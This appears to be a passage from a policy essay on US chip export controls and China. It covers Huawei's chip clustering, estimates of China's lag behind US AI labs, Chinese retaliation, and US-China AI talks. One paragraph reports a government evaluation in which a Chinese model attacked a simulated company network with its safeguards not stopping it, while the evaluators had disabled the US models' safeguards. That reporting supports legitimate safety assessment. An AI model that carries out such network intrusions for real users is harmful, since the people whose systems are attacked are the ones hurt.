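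Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its Ascend processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it has about 1.7 times the computing power of a leading Nvidia system with 72 processors. It also uses about four times as much electricity, but China has plenty, so this is less of a problem there than it would be in California. Supplying the processors is harder, because the system needs more than five times as many and Huawei's suppliers struggle to make enough. Many of the early Ascend processors contained parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary, in breach of the controls, so they weren't good evidence of what Chinese factories could do.

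### How far behind China is

The best recent estimate comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and finds the first day a public proprietary model matched that score.

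On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so China was about three months behind. The gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. If Moonshot first offered the model on 23 October, as The Next Web reported, the gap was 52 days then.

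Other measurements have given longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its own index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it was eight months behind the US frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Gap |
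|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

The gap has probably shrunk, but the table makes the trend look neater than it is because each row uses different tests. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how much the choice of test matters. In one Artificial Analysis ranking, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out 37 and 7 days earlier, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to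 Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But on the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

It did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It got to step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test on 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models managed it about 20 times. (The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying.)

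*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Raschka's three-month estimate could therefore be too low for tasks that developers haven't practised. It also leaves out unreleased models, which may put American labs further ahead. But it covers only open-weight models, so the gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a stronger closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so openness doesn't explain China's position.

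A three-month lag also matters more than it used to. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about 60% as long, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks 25% as long.

### What the gap can show about the controls

The gap alone doesn't show how well the controls work, because that depends on how far behind Chinese labs would have been if they could have bought any chips they wanted. They might have been level, or ahead. The complaints from Liang and Moonshot suggest that the controls slowed them down, and several months seems a reasonable guess, but no study has isolated the effect.

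The gap is better evidence against the larger hopes for the policy. After four years of controls, the American lead on public models is far smaller than the one to two years that Scott Alexander expected from a tenfold advantage in compute. Leaks in the controls, distillation and the open publication of methods explain some of the difference. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has yet tried strict controls. The rule on overseas data centres is closer to strict, and its effect on Chinese releases in 2027 should help show whether stricter controls work, if analysts can separate it from the effect of the crackdown on distillation.

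A three-month lead also gives American labs little time for caution. The six-month pause in Dario Amodei's argument is twice as long as that lead and would erase it, unless Chinese labs slowed down too because they had fewer new American models to copy.

### Did the controls provoke China?

Chinese officials have often blamed the controls for poor relations, but a government has reasons to complain about any restriction. A change in what China did would be better evidence if it came after the controls, affected the targeted technology more than others, and reversed when Washington eased the controls. Internal documents giving the controls as the reason for the change would be better still.

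By this standard, the controls caused trade retaliation. On 2 December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended those measures for a year.

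There is also good evidence that the controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, although that drive began earlier. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and named chips as a priority in its Made in China 2025 programme the next year. But the 2024 fund is as large as the first two combined, and the controls gave Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to help Huawei improve. Huawei would have found far fewer customers if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China.

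No public evidence comes close to showing that the controls pushed China's government into a race to AGI, which is the claim that matters most to critics in the AI risk community. The state has not announced such a race, and its largest known commitments are to chips and the spread of ordinary AI. China's companies did become more ambitious after 2022, but ChatGPT's success and then DeepSeek's would have encouraged them even without the controls. Minutes of a leadership meeting that linked the chip rules to a new AGI programme would change this assessment, as would a sudden transfer of state computing power to one lab soon after a new round of controls.

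There is better evidence that the controls hurt cooperation on safety, but it consists mostly of Chinese statements. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, have imposed round after round of export controls and formed exclusive clubs. The essay says this has kept trust between the major powers falling and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessments. The same essay contains the warning about human survival, so even an author who takes that danger seriously cites the controls as an obstacle. The complaint may also be a bargaining position. The extract that the journal's website later published did not include the passage.

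Chinese safety advocates have said less in public about chips. The remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai was about American talk of dominance, not the controls. Chinese work on safety also continued while the controls were in force. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments, and in early 2025 Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes.

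### How much of this belongs to safety advocates

Even if China clearly reacted to American policy, the AI risk community would not be responsible for all of that reaction. Beijing was also responding to tariffs, the campaign against Huawei, investment bans and arms sales to Taiwan. If Congress would have limited AI chip sales a year or two later anyway, the officials from CSET are responsible only for making the reaction happen sooner.

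One of the sharpest Chinese reactions followed a US decision to loosen the controls, a move many safety advocates had opposed. In July 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The decision and Lutnick's remarks together pushed China towards its own chips.

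The community's ideas may have had a wider influence through the idea that one side could win the AI race permanently. But Lutnick was talking about market share, as were many of the officials whose language offended Beijing. The advocates' separate effect on Chinese intentions is therefore probably small compared with the effect of American policy as a whole. It could be larger for the chip industry, where the 2022 rules changed Chinese incentives the most.

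### The talks

Some cooperation on AI between the United States and China continued despite the chip controls. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and within a month China had signed the Bletchley declaration and agreed with Joe Biden to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. They held no second round under Biden, but that November he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

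China can be open about its reasons when it ends talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks and cited American arms sales to Taiwan. It hasn't broken off AI talks in this way over chip controls.

Under Trump, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports former American officials' argument that talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

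Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would be in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's name for all AI.

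Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience in November that the talks were meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

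Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed the dangers of AI even though a new restriction on Chinese AI, the rule on overseas data centres, took effect that day. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting was brief and added little, jacquesthibs notes.

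On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the law professor Gilad Abiri, still described the next round of talks as due that month. It is unclear whether the talks took place. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would go well beyond warning each other after something goes wrong.
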